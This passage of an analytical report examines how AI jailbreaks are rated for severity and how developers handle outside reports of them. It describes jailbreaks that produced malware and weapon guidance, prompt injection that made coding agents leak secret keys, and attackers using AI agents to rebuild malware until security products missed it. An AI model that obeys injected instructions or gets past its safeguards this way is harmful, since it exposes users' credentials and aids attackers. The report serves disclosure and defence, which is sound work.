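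Mitchell reports Anthropic's examples from both ends of the scale, and few people would dispute either rating. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a website's input, is CJS-0 if it comes from common tutorials.

### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a widely used Java logging library. It became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on vulnerable servers. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding this flaw and scores the jailbreak at different dates.

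Anthropic would rate a jailbreak that helps an attacker find Log4Shell as more severe in December 2021 than today. It assumes that no other tool or model could find the flaw then. Now the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it, so Anthropic puts the capability gain from the same jailbreak at zero and rates it CJS-0.

This makes sense if the rating indicates how urgently the developer should respond. In 2021 the developer would have needed to block the technique and warn Log4j's maintainers. Blocking it now would mainly inconvenience people checking old servers.

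The example also helps explain why the draft gives assessors discretion to raise a rating for critical, hard-to-find flaws. A technique that could find only Log4Shell would have scored zero for breadth even in 2021, because it worked on a single vulnerability. The total score might then have understated the danger of a flaw in such widely used software.

Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available when someone assesses the jailbreak, so a slow assessment can lower a researcher's rating. This would happen if a developer took three months to look at a serious jailbreak and a competitor released a model that finds the same flaws in the meantime. A programme could avoid this by comparing the jailbreak with the tools available on the date of the report when it decides credit or payment, and with current tools when it decides how quickly to act.

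In its example, Anthropic assumes that nothing else could have found Log4Shell in 2021. A real assessor would have to check this. A single success by a weaker model would show that the jailbreak added little, but failures by five other models wouldn't rule out success by a sixth, or by the same five with better instructions. High scores for capability gain will therefore always be less certain than scores of zero.

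### Scoring the Amazon report

By the end of June, Anthropic considered all the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 to be minor. The table below applies the four axes to what the company and Katie Moussouris have said about Amazon's findings. The scores are unofficial, and Anthropic did not assign them.

| Axis | Evidence | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models reproduced the vulnerabilities and the exploit demonstration | Zero for the reported results, unknown for harder targets |
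| Breadth | The technique worked on several flaws, but mostly for one kind of task | Low, but above zero |
| Ease of weaponisation | The request was simple, but the researchers did further manual work | Somewhere in the middle |
| Discoverability | Many people could think of the request, but Amazon reported it privately | High or zero, depending on the reading |

The reported results rate CJS-0 because the assessor stops at capability gain. The simplicity of the technique, which worried the government, would not affect the rating. This rating is consistent with Anthropic's position in June, though the company published the scale only after the dispute.

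The capability gain score of zero is less well supported if it has to cover everything the technique might unlock, because Anthropic's replication did not include unfamiliar code. El lado del mal cites two benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, on which Mythos was far ahead of other models at creating exploits. If the technique gave attackers even part of that ability, its capability gain would be well above zero and the other axes would matter. The draft doesn't specify whether an assessor should score the outputs in a report or the technique's potential. The potential is more important for a government deciding whether to leave a model online.

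Anthropic's rubric gives the full discoverability score to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public, and a zero to one reported confidentially. These rules can conflict, and Amazon's technique arguably met both descriptions at first. A sensible assessor would give more weight to its simplicity, because anyone else could ask a model to repair some code even if Amazon kept the technique private.

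Moussouris argued that nobody could remove the capability without weakening the model for defenders (quoted in Willison, 2026), which could even have supported a higher rating. Under Anthropic's draft, assessors have a reason to raise the level when a jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability and will take a long time to patch. Anthropic's new classifier has since made that reason less relevant to Amazon's specific technique. It is also unclear whether assessors can raise a level after stopping at zero.

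### What the scale leaves out

None of the four axes measures whether the model broke its developer's rules. A jailbreak that got Fable 5 to write simple ransomware offering nothing beyond samples already in circulation would rate CJS-0, even though Anthropic prohibits this outright. A jailbreak that got the model to fix a harmless bug after the classifier had wrongly blocked the request would also rate CJS-0. A developer would presumably treat these cases very differently, but the rating does not distinguish them.

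The breach is worth recording because a safeguard that fails on old ransomware may also fail on something new. But it is better left out of the severity score, because developers draw their rules differently and identical code would get a higher score from a strict developer than from a lenient one. A developer could publish the breach and the severity score side by side. Amazon's exploit demonstration might then appear as "high-risk dual use, CJS-0", and a government reading this would know that a safeguard had failed and that the failure had probably given attackers nothing.

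The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, has since released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, describes it as strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write it. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime. Kumari, in *Explained*, lists OpenAI as a member of the Forum. OpenAI was not in the initial group behind Anthropic's draft, so the Forum's version has a better chance of becoming a common standard.

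*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a scale for the US government to use and takes a different approach to one of the axes. It appeared on 26 June, before Anthropic's full draft. The three proposals compare roughly as follows.

| What the assessor scores | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum, version 1.0 | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to an attacker | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
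| Range of uses | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
| Effort needed for an attack | Ease of weaponisation | Ease of deployment | No separate axis |
| Availability of the technique | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
| How long the jailbreak holds | No separate axis | No separate axis | Depth |
| Breach of a stated rule | None | None | None |

The Forum scores each component from 0 to 3. It groups capability gain and scope under severity, and the two measures of ease under likelihood. Tom's Hardware describes a jailbroken model that helps someone flood a website with traffic. Criminals can already buy that service, so the jailbreak scores zero for capability gain unless it produces a better attack than they could buy. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with a zero can still do harm, and that developers should handle it through their usage policies and ordinary security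 ratings. This addresses the missing axis more clearly than Anthropic's "informational" label, because it specifies which processes should handle the breach.

A 3 for capability gain, the top of the Forum's scale, means that the jailbroken model performs cyberattacks about as well as a model without safeguards. This could cause confusion with weak models, because a jailbreak that removed every restriction from a small, outdated model would meet that description and still give attackers nothing new. The Forum treats capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, so assessors need to agree on whether matching a model without safeguards or giving attackers something new takes priority.

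Resilient Cyber makes a broader complaint, drawn from two decades of scoring software flaws, that a severity score ignores where the affected system runs. The same jailbreak is a nuisance in a customer service chatbot and a serious danger in an agent that can change a company's live servers. The newsletter's author helped found a competing project, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System of the software security group OWASP, but the criticism applies to any scale that rates techniques in isolation. The newsletter cites research finding that choosing which software flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based deadlines for US agencies with a method that gives more weight to circumstances.

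One circumstance is whether attackers are already using a jailbreak. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that someone will exploit a given software flaw within 30 days, whereas jailbreak scales estimate only how easily someone could use a jailbreak. Anthropic considers active use when deciding how to respond, and says it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately for the most severe jailbreaks. But its example is a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, which doesn't cover the many less severe attacks that could be underway.

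### Whether jailbroken answers work

A jailbreak can also score low because the answers it produces are bad. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly, Lu and colleagues found that researchers had often exaggerated how well jailbreaks worked, partly because common tests counted almost any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. Their test gave refusals zero and scored other answers on how specific and convincing they were. Its scores matched human judgments more closely, and they showed that many apparently successful jailbreaks were much less effective than they had seemed.

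The team also tried jailbreaks on a model that had no safety training, and its answers still got worse. This suggests that some jailbreaks impair the model's abilities. A convoluted request may leave it less able to solve the underlying problem.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy models lose when they are jailbroken. Nobody can safely check whether bomb instructions work, so the researchers made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology. They then applied eight jailbreaks and compared the models' accuracy with what it had been before the restriction. All the jailbreaks got past the refusals in mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92 per cent. The size of the loss varied by jailbreak, so a low success rate and low-quality answers are separate problems for an attacker.

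Both experiments used models that developers have long since replaced, and we can't tell from them how large the loss of ability would be for Fable 5. We might also expect little loss in the Amazon case, because the researchers made an ordinary request for a repair and the model didn't have to work through a disguise. The techniques that look most like normal use may preserve the most ability.

Grading has improved since then but remains difficult. In *JADES*, Chu, Li and colleagues (2025) say that deciding whether a jailbreak has succeeded is an unresolved problem, and that existing methods often misread models' answers. Their system splits a harmful question into weighted sub-questions, scores the answer to each and combines the scores. A long, confident answer that leaves out the important part should therefore score low.

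Partial marks can be misleading for code, though. Suppose an exploit has three parts, weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model gets only the first wrong. The weighted score is 0.5, but the exploit may do nothing, and an expert may be able to finish it in a few minutes. Assessors can at least test code by running it in an isolated system against a target they control, which they can't do with instructions for a pathogen. A report of a coding jailbreak is much stronger if it includes the result, and an assessor should record how much of the final code a person had to write.

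### Real attacks with generated code

Attackers run their own tests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One involved a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly connected with Ukraine and European governments. The group's AI agents monitored whether security products had detected its malware. When one had, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer recognised it, and the group then prepared it for live operations.

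This is better evidence that generated code can help an attacker than a grader's opinion is, because the code had to get past real security products. Security companies used to slow such groups down by publishing ways to detect their tools, which forced the groups to spend time and money on new ones. Anthropic now thinks that generated code could, at least in theory, let capable attackers rebuild their tools faster than defenders can respond.

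In another set of cases, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters used Claude in large-scale data theft and extortion. One operator ran a system that searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys left in the code. Another affiliate extracted more than 2,100 sets of access tokens for the accounts of over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. One attacker claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, the same person was both a bounty hunter and an intruder at those companies, and a developer could have learned very little from the code alone about which purpose it served.

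All the attackers in the cyber cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which is encouraging but weak evidence that their safeguards work. Fable 5 was available for only about nine weeks of the period, Mythos went to selected organisations, and the company can report only the misuse it detects. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and novel, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

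The models in these cases, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, are among the weaker models that Anthropic used to show that Fable 5 had given Amazon's researchers nothing new. If a jailbreak of Fable 5 yielded only code that those models could also write, it would score zero for capability gain on the severity scale, even though attackers had done serious harm with the same kind of help.

Anthropic uses the word "uplift" in two ways, which causes much of the difficulty. In its threat report, uplift is the extra harm people cause with AI compared with what they would cause without it. In the severity scale, it is what a jailbreak adds to existing tools, including other AI models. A group that works ten times faster with Haiku than without AI has gained a lot in the first sense, but may gain nothing in the second by switching to a jailbroken Fable 5. The second meaning suits a decision about one jailbreak,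 but a CJS-0 rating does not mean the code is harmless.

The threat report also suggests that exploits get too much attention. Anthropic considers the risk greater across the whole course of an attack, where AI lets people work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. It measures uplift by speed, scale and depth. The severity scale can partly reflect speed by counting techniques that accelerate experts as a capability gain. But a proof of concept alone shows little about how many companies an attacker could reach in a day.

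### When the baseline keeps rising

Every new model that can write exploits makes the next jailbreak look less serious. Suppose three developers release models in the same month, and all three models can find flaws that no earlier model could. Each developer can show that a jailbreak of its model gives attackers nothing they couldn't get from the other two. Jailbreaks of all three models would rate CJS-0, even though attackers could do much more than a month before.

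A developer can raise the baseline by releasing its own models. Five of the eight models that Anthropic said could reproduce Amazon's exploit demonstration were its own. Attackers can use those models, and there is no sign that Anthropic released them to raise the baseline. Still, a company that puts light safeguards on its cheaper models makes jailbreaks of its best model look less serious.

The reply is that a rating should help a developer decide what to fix. If anyone can download a model that writes the same exploit, blocking it in other models won't stop an attacker and will deprive defenders of a useful tool. The Forum's framework explicitly adopts this reasoning. Tom's Hardware explains that the framework's baseline will shift as models improve, so a rating of zero in 2026 won't mean the same as one in 2028.

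That reply works well for downloadable models, because nobody can recall every copy. It works less well for hosted models, because their developers can still block the behaviour, and if they all did, attackers would lose access to it. The baseline can fall as well as rise, though Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows it moving in only one direction. It would help if the baseline counted only what other hosted models provide without a jailbreak. Otherwise two developers with equally weak safeguards could each cite the other's failure as a reason to do nothing.

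A developer that uses a moving baseline also needs a fixed one, such as what a jailbreak gives an attacker compared with having no AI at all. Anthropic measures uplift this way in its threat report. This second figure could show that the overall danger was growing even if the rating for urgent response fell to zero. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to meet model providers every month and track whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Those meetings could reveal a trend that no single jailbreak rating would.

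### When harmless answers add up

An attacker may not need any answer that is dangerous on its own. The Russian group used AI to research and register internet domains, set up servers and organise stolen files. IT staff do similar work every day, and an AI company that assessed each answer separately would have little reason to block most of it. The same is true of some code. A script that searches an app for exposed passwords is useful to the app's owner, and it becomes part of an attack only when someone else uses them to log in.

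Anthropic's draft covers some combinations. Its breadth score partly accounts for attacks that need several steps, and assessors can raise the level when a jailbreak combines with other open findings. But they can do this only if they know about both findings, and an attacker may have found one of them on a competitor's model. Many of the answers an attacker combines won't involve a jailbreak, so nobody will report them.

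Anthropic notes that publicly available agent frameworks now automate each stage of an attack, and that lone individuals have sustained campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. This weakens another argument, that putting the pieces together is the hard part, so an attacker who can turn a dozen innocent answers into a working intrusion already has most of the necessary skill and gets fairly little from the model. That argument was more convincing when people had to put the pieces together themselves.

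For this reason, the CNAS proposal to score depth is a useful addition. It distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one answer from one that holds through a conversation or a long agent task. In an agent task, the model itself can plan the steps and combine the results. CNAS says that, according to the Fable 5 model card, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a single-exchange jailbreak within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. These two versions could have very different consequences, but Anthropic's scale has no axis that directly separates them.

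Even a better scale would rate only the jailbreaks that someone reports. To catch an attack built from ordinary requests, a developer has to use offline monitoring to look at what an account does over time. A sequence of requests can reveal a purpose that no single request does, particularly if the account also handles stolen data. But an attacker can divide the work among several companies' models so that each company sees only a harmless part. Anthropic says it shared intelligence from its cases with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, but it could do that only after noticing something suspicious in the activity it could see.

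## What people who report jailbreaks hear back

A developer's monitoring can find misuse only in activity that the developer can see, so the company also needs outsiders to report weaknesses. Whether they report again may depend on the answer they get. Public accounts describe five kinds of reply:

- an automatic receipt and nothing more
- closure, because the developer considers the finding out of scope, already known or intended behaviour
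- disagreement about how severe the finding is
- a fix that the developer makes without notice
- acceptance, often with payment

The same report can get different responses over time. GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, closed a report about its coding agent, then reopened it and paid the reporter in March 2026. Other people say they got no reply.

### Receipts without answers

In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI, through the company's safety email address for model problems. He included screenshots of several harmful answers, one of them with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. In an article published in August 2026, more than nine months later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that he had received only an automated response.

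They don't say whether the email contained the full prompt. Without it, xAI's staff could not have reproduced the result, and they might also have doubted that the chemistry was accurate. But they could have asked for the prompt, and chemical weapons are a serious enough subject to justify having an expert check the chemistry. If Barton-Cooper's account is complete, xAI handled the report badly, whatever its staff thought of the finding.

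When he and Gleave marked a response as unsafe using Google's feedback tools, they got no acknowledgement and had no way to follow what happened next. Google also lets users report content that is unlawful in their country, but warns that submitting the form "does not guarantee that any action will be taken". This is reasonable for a button that anyone can press, but it leaves someone reporting a universal jailbreak with less than Barton-Cooper got from xAI, whose automated email at least showed that the message had arrived.

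Anthropic's reply to a Dutch report about Claude is harder to establish. Kevin Zwaan, a hacker at the security firm Q-Cyber, got Claude Sonnet 4.5 to produce working malware. In January 2026 the technology site Techzine wrote that he had recently disclosed the problem to Anthropic and expected a fix fairly soon. The article contains no response from the company. According to van der Hoeven's *Dutch ethical hacker jailbreaks Anthropic AI*, the finding drew the attention of the police, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and Anthropic's headquarters. Techzine's *ChatGPT easily bypasses its own guardrails; all LLMs are inherently unsafe* describes the research as having "ended up at Anthropic", a phrase that doesn't show whether the company investigated it or only received it.

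Techzine's reporter saw parts of the conversation with Claude, so the finding doesn't rest on Zwaan's word alone. But Q-Cyber sells security advice and benefits from the publicity, so it has little reason to dwell on a helpful reply.

People who know staff at a developer can also contact them directly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have had to do this with staff on the relevant teams to draw attention to their findings. Ines, the hypothetical researcher with an exploit-writing jailbreak, probably doesn't know anyone to contact.

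### How to recognise a review

If a developer acknowledges a report without reviewing it, the reply contains nothing specific to that report. The reporter may receive exactly the same email if staff did assess the finding but the company decided not to share the result.

A specific question from the company is good evidence that someone has read the report. In October 2025 the security researcher Aonan Guan reported a way to hijack one of Anthropic's coding tools. The company asked whether he could use the same technique to steal more sensitive data, such as access tokens, and he showed that he could. Asking that question required understanding his finding. Other responses would also show that a review took place, such as a severity score, the result of an attempt to reproduce the problem, or a reason for closing the report that refers to its details.

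When a developer sends none of these, the reporter can try the technique again a few weeks later. If the technique no longer works, the developer may have fixed it because of this report or someone else's, or may have replaced the model. If it still works, staff may never have looked at the report, or they may have decided that a fix would block too many harmless requests. Only the developer's records can show which explanation is right, and only if they include who tested the finding, on which model version, and what happened.

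A developer can confirm that it reviewed a report without revealing much. It could tell Ines that an employee had tested her prompt on a given date and that the case was closed, while declining to discuss severity or fixes. Ines might still be unhappy, but she would know that resending the report was pointless and could decide what to do next.

### Three replies to a security flaw

Guan's report is a useful comparison because it concerned a conventional security harm. After finding the problem in Anthropic's tool, he worked with researchers from Johns Hopkins University to test similar attacks on coding agents from Google and GitHub. All three agents run on GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated tasks for software projects. The agents read text written by outsiders, and the researchers put instructions in that text, a technique called prompt injection, to make the agents reveal a project's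 secret keys and access tokens.

The attack does not threaten every project. According to Guan's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), GitHub by default withholds secrets from the most common kind of outside contribution, though some projects change that setting. When the attack succeeds, there is an obvious victim and the stolen keys prove that it worked, whereas jailbreak reports often have neither an obvious victim nor such proof.

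Lyons (2026) writes in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that Anthropic paid Guan $100 in November 2025, about a month after he reported the flaw. Anthropic rated the flaw critical and raised its CVSS score from 9.3 to 9.4. It told Guan that the tool was "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", but it blocked one command he had used and added a warning to its documentation. Guan says an attacker can get the same result with a different command.

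Google accepted the report on its Gemini agent and paid $1,337. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* lists the amount as undisclosed, but Guan gives it in his post.

GitHub first closed Guan's report on its Copilot agent as "Informative". It called the problem a known issue that posed no significant security risk, and said its staff could not reproduce it. These reasons are hard to reconcile, since a company that already knows about a problem should be able to recognise it. Guan then examined the agent's code and showed GitHub that the company had built a protection against this outcome. GitHub reopened the report and paid him $500, but still described the problem as a known limitation of the design. It said his report had prompted useful internal discussions.

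Guan won that argument because he could point to a specification. GitHub had written code to keep secrets from the agent, and he had obtained them anyway. People who report jailbreaks usually have only a general usage policy to cite, and they can't inspect the classifier to show what its makers intended. Anthropic's published list of cyber uses gives them something more specific to cite, at least for Fable 5.

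Lyons reports that none of the three companies issued a CVE identifier or a public advisory, and none answered her questions. Guan told her that some users had pinned their projects to a vulnerable version and might never learn of the danger. When installed software is fixed, the users at risk are the people who most need to be told, but here the fix was known to the person who reported the flaw and not to them.

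An advisory matters less for a hosted chatbot than for installed software, because the developer can update a classifier for everyone at once. But a business that relied on the safeguard while it was failing might want to check its records, and another developer's safeguards might have the same weakness. A brief notice after the fix would help both, even if it didn't explain how the jailbreak worked.

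Companies may be changing how they respond to reported security flaws. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*, which covers findings from August, reports that Anthropic released several patches and assigned a CVE identifier for a later prompt injection flaw in Claude Code. Google and OpenAI also released mitigations for flaws in their coding agents.

### Intended behaviour and disputed severity

Developers often reply that a product is working as intended. The Register's opinion piece *AI vendors' response to security flaws* (2026) criticises Anthropic for giving this answer about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to other software. Researchers said a design flaw in MCP put as many as 200,000 servers at risk of complete takeover, and repeatedly asked the company to fix it at the source. Anthropic told them that the behaviour was "an explicit part" of how such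 servers work, and that the design was not a secure default.

By April 2026, ten tools and agents that use MCP had received CVE identifiers for serious flaws. The flaws came from a choice that Anthropic considered part of MCP's design. The researchers wanted a single fix in the shared code, which they said could have protected software with more than 150 million downloads. Under Anthropic's approach, each developer who uses MCP has to secure their own product.

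When a company replies that the reported output is "intended behaviour", that is a much better answer than only confirming that it received the report, because it gives a reason that other people can dispute. The answer is also sometimes correct, as it would be if someone reported that a coding model had fixed a bug when asked.

Disagreement about severity is harder to judge from outside. Gleave and Barton-Cooper report that even Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, has had an uneven experience. They write that developers listen but dispute how severe the findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. This passage of the article names no company or finding, so readers can't tell who had the better case.

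A developer benefits from a low rating, but an honest assessor may also assign one if other models give the same answer to anyone who asks. An outside programme can rate a jailbreak low too, as 0DIN (2026) did for one that affected three Claude models. A company may also raise a rating, as Anthropic did for Guan's flaw after he showed what an attacker could steal.

### Published deadlines and actual waits

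Developers promise faster answers to reports of security flaws than to reports of jailbreaks, and some promise no response time for jailbreaks. Anthropic's help page for reporting universal jailbreaks gives no response time, although that page concerns biological threats. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised round-the-clock monitoring, which should help staff notice urgent reports but does not commit them to answering.

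Kloster (2026), who reported a jailbreak of Claude, says Anthropic's disclosure policy commits the company to acknowledging submissions within three business days. In a self-published timeline, Kloster describes sending six emails to six Anthropic addresses and receiving no acknowledgement in 27 days. The timeline ends on 31 March 2026, so the first email must have gone out on 4 March, 19 business days earlier.

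Anthropic may not have broken its commitment, because the policy covers flaws in its systems and services and the company handles jailbreaks separately. But a reporter can't be expected to know that, and an automatic reply with the right address would have avoided the confusion. Kloster had offered confidentiality on condition that the disclosure process worked, and then published the finding in full after 27 days. That was a short wait for a possibly dangerous method, compared with the older embargoes of a few months.

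In *Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude*, another self-published complaint, AIM-Nelson alleges that a report of a universal jailbreak went unanswered for 94 days. The repository advertises a disclosure record, which could prove that someone sent a message, but not that it reached the right team or described a real flaw.

The cases with a known channel compare as follows.

| Finding | Channel | Date of report | Reply | Time |
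|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak reported to xAI | Safety email address | October 2025 | Automated response | Nothing further after more than nine months |
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave's trial of Google's tools | Feedback button in the product | By August 2026 | None | No way to track a report |
| Hijacking of Anthropic's coding tool | HackerOne | October 2025 | Accepted, $100 | About a month to payment |
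| Hijacking of GitHub's Copilot agent | HackerOne | By March 2026 | Closed, reopened, $500 | Paid in March 2026 |
| Kloster's jailbreak of Claude | Six email addresses | March 2026 | None, by Kloster's account | 27 days until publication |

The two security reports submitted through HackerOne received a decision, but the jailbreak reports sent by email did not. Five cases are far too few to establish a rule, but a plausible reason is that a bounty platform gives each report a number and a status that someone has to change, while an email can sit in a shared inbox that no particular person has to clear.

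### Why developers say so little

Some reports probably go unanswered because companies receive so many. Sending reports in bulk can take little effort. On 25 May 2026, a bug hunter sent seven in one session, mostly by automating a web browser, according to the hunter's public log, *Security Research Ops* (theluckystrike, 2026). Two went to Anthropic through HackerOne, three went through GitHub's private reporting feature, and two went to Microsoft. HackerOne blocked an eighth report because the hunter had used up a quota of trial reports, and imposed a 30-day wait.

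The hunter's dashboard showed a value of $13,804 for the work. After allowing for the chance that companies would reject the reports or had already received them, the hunter put the realistic figure at $611, about 4 per cent of that. Sending reports with such poor prospects can still make sense when it takes almost no effort, but most of the work falls on the recipients. If each of the seven reports took two hours to assess, that single session would have created nearly two days of work for them.

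These were ordinary security reports, and one person's log isn't enough to tell how common the practice is. But a language model can also write the prompts and covering email for a jailbreak report, and an assessor who opens forty nearly identical messages may miss an important one.

People who report a jailbreak and hear nothing may write again or try other addresses, adding to the backlog. A receipt with a case number and a decision date would take very little effort to send and would discourage some of these repeat messages, provided that the developer kept to the date.

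A developer also takes a risk when it confirms that a jailbreak works, because it usually can't tell whether the sender is a researcher or a criminal who wants the model's output checked. The risk is greatest in biology and chemistry, where someone may have a detailed answer without knowing whether it is accurate. If the developer's experts reply that the finding is critical, they have told the sender that the instructions are accurate. With code, the sender can usually run the program to see whether it works, so a confirmation reveals much less.

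That difference would justify brief replies about weapons and fuller ones about exploits, but not ignoring either kind of report. A developer can ask for more detail, or confirm that a person has reviewed the message, without saying whether the answer was right.

People who report jailbreaks also take a risk, because testing for harmful output breaks developers' usage policies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that safe-harbour promises may not apply to jailbreaks if the programme excludes them. Reporters may therefore stay anonymous or leave out details, which makes it harder for the developer to check the finding or ask about it.

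### Whether liability rewards silence

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may also stay silent because they fear lawsuits. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that this fear can deter a developer from documenting its models' risks, because the record "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence".

A cautious lawyer might prefer that a developer's staff write no assessments of reported jailbreaks, and might also advise against any reply that admits a problem. A criminal could later use a reported jailbreak to cause harm, and the victims could sue. If staff had reproduced the jailbreak six months earlier and rated it critical, the victims could show that the company knew of the danger. If nobody had assessed the report, the company could say that it hadn't known.

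But the sender can keep the email and the automated receipt, and victims could use them to argue that the company ignored a warning. A court may well judge that more harshly than a reasonable mistake made after an investigation, so leaving a detailed report unread is poor protection. The liability argument is a better reason not to invite reports, or to offer only a feedback button with no space to describe a method, because the company then receives fewer warnings that it might have to explain later.

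Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI, as evidence that developers worry about liability. OpenAI testified in favour of it in April 2026 but retreated after a public backlash. Anthropic lobbied against the bill from the start, and a spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

This shows that OpenAI, like most large companies, cared about lawsuits, but it doesn't connect that concern to any unanswered report. OpenAI runs more than one programme for safety findings. The silence Barton-Cooper experienced came from xAI, and Kloster and AIM-Nelson complain of silence from Anthropic, which opposed the bill. Short staffing, misdirected email and the flood of poor reports could explain all of these cases without any legal motive. Internal advice telling staff not to assess or answer reports would be much stronger evidence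 of a legal motive, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't claim to have such evidence. They say only that silence "may reflect more" than disorganisation.

### Cases that never become public

People who feel ignored have more reason to publish about their experience than people who received a polite answer. Suppose a developer handles 900 of 1,000 reports well and ignores the other 100. If one in 20 of the ignored reporters publishes a complaint and one in 300 of the rest publishes a favourable account, the public will see five complaints and three favourable accounts, even though the developer handled 90 per cent of reports well.

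Confidentiality terms hide more of the successes. A participant in a private biology bounty may have received a quick, careful review and a large payment but be unable to talk about it. The same terms would hide a bad experience, so the missing cases may not all favour the developers.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Davies describes two years of work on universal jailbreaks with most of the leading developers, including tests of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 with OpenAI. His team jailbroke every frontier model it attacked, although better safeguards had made the work significantly harder. Developers evidently listen to some people who break their models, but they chose to work with his team, and a stranger who writes to a general inbox can't expect the same treatment.

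Orderly disclosure through a third party also attracts little notice. Monica Muranyi's discovery of the low-severity Claude jailbreak resulted in an entry in 0DIN's database. The entry credits her and gives a disclosure date of 19 August 2025 and a publication date of 11 August 2026, nearly a year later.

Statistics on companies' responses would show how typical the complaints are, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that policymakers and the public can't see how quickly developers respond to misuse risks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, considered disclosure and bug bounties in its Summer 2026 index. It gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. These grades cover much more than reports from outsiders, so someone reporting a jailbreak can't use them to predict whether the company will reply.

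A developer could publish the number of jailbreak reports it receives, the share that a person tried to reproduce, the median time to a decision and the number that led to a fix. None of these figures would reveal a jailbreak technique. Average time to first response would not be enough on its own, because automatic receipts would bring it close to zero and xAI's handling of Barton-Cooper's email would count as a fast reply.

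## Who should judge a report

Response statistics would show how often a developer assesses the jailbreaks people report to it, but not whether it assesses them fairly. The developer usually grades the reports alone. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading rules, allow appeals, and eventually hand the grading to an independent body. People have tried several parts of this scheme, but not all of it.

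### What the developer knows

The best argument for leaving the decision to the developer is that outsiders can't see much of the evidence. The developer has the usage records, can run the model with and without its safeguards, and knows how those safeguards are set up. For example, an assessor with only Pliny's screenshots couldn't have checked Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 did not write some of the answers.

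But a developer can give outsiders some of this access. Anthropic says CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards. Gleave's FAR.AI tests models for developers before release. Someone grading a jailbreak could ask for the relevant log entries under a similar arrangement, though the developer would still choose what to share.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to grade their own safeguards leniently. Companies like to boast that their models withstood outside testing, so admitting that a universal jailbreak worked is embarrassing. Standards also differ so much that a jailbreak one company puts in its top category might hardly interest another.

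Even an honest low severity grade is less useful if nobody believes it. Anthropic called Amazon's finding minor, but the US government still imposed export controls. Anthropic has since begun drafting a shared severity standard with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but these companies also develop AI models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want standards bodies to turn such drafts into a standard that no single vendor controls.

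The developer is best placed to establish the facts, such as whether the prompt worked and which safeguard it got past. Once those facts are available, an outside expert can judge how serious the failure was at least as well as the developer can.

### A published rubric with an appeal

Under Barton-Cooper and Gleave's first proposal, the developer would still assign the initial grade. Each company would publish a rubric detailed enough for an expert in the field to tell whether a jailbreak counts as high severity. A reporter who disputed the grade could ask an independent expert to apply the same rubric. The company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include these cases in published statistics.

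Suppose a developer closes the exploit report from Ines, our hypothetical researcher, on the grounds that an older model can write the same code. With a public rubric, she could check whether the rules include that comparison, and she could try the older model herself. She would have grounds for an appeal if the older model couldn't write the code, and otherwise she could drop the matter.

The expert could not force the company to fix anything. Pressure to do so would come from the statistics, which would mean little until there were enough appeals to show a pattern. The proposal also leaves open who would choose and pay the expert. If the company did both, the conflict of interest would remain.

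A detailed rubric for biology could be as sensitive as the questions in the biology bounties. A developer could show that rubric only to vetted experts and publish its cybersecurity rubric in full, as Anthropic has done with its draft severity scale.

### The OLMo exercise

A grader also needs to know what the model was supposed to do. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to judge reports against a model's documentation. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 participants spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They prepared 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

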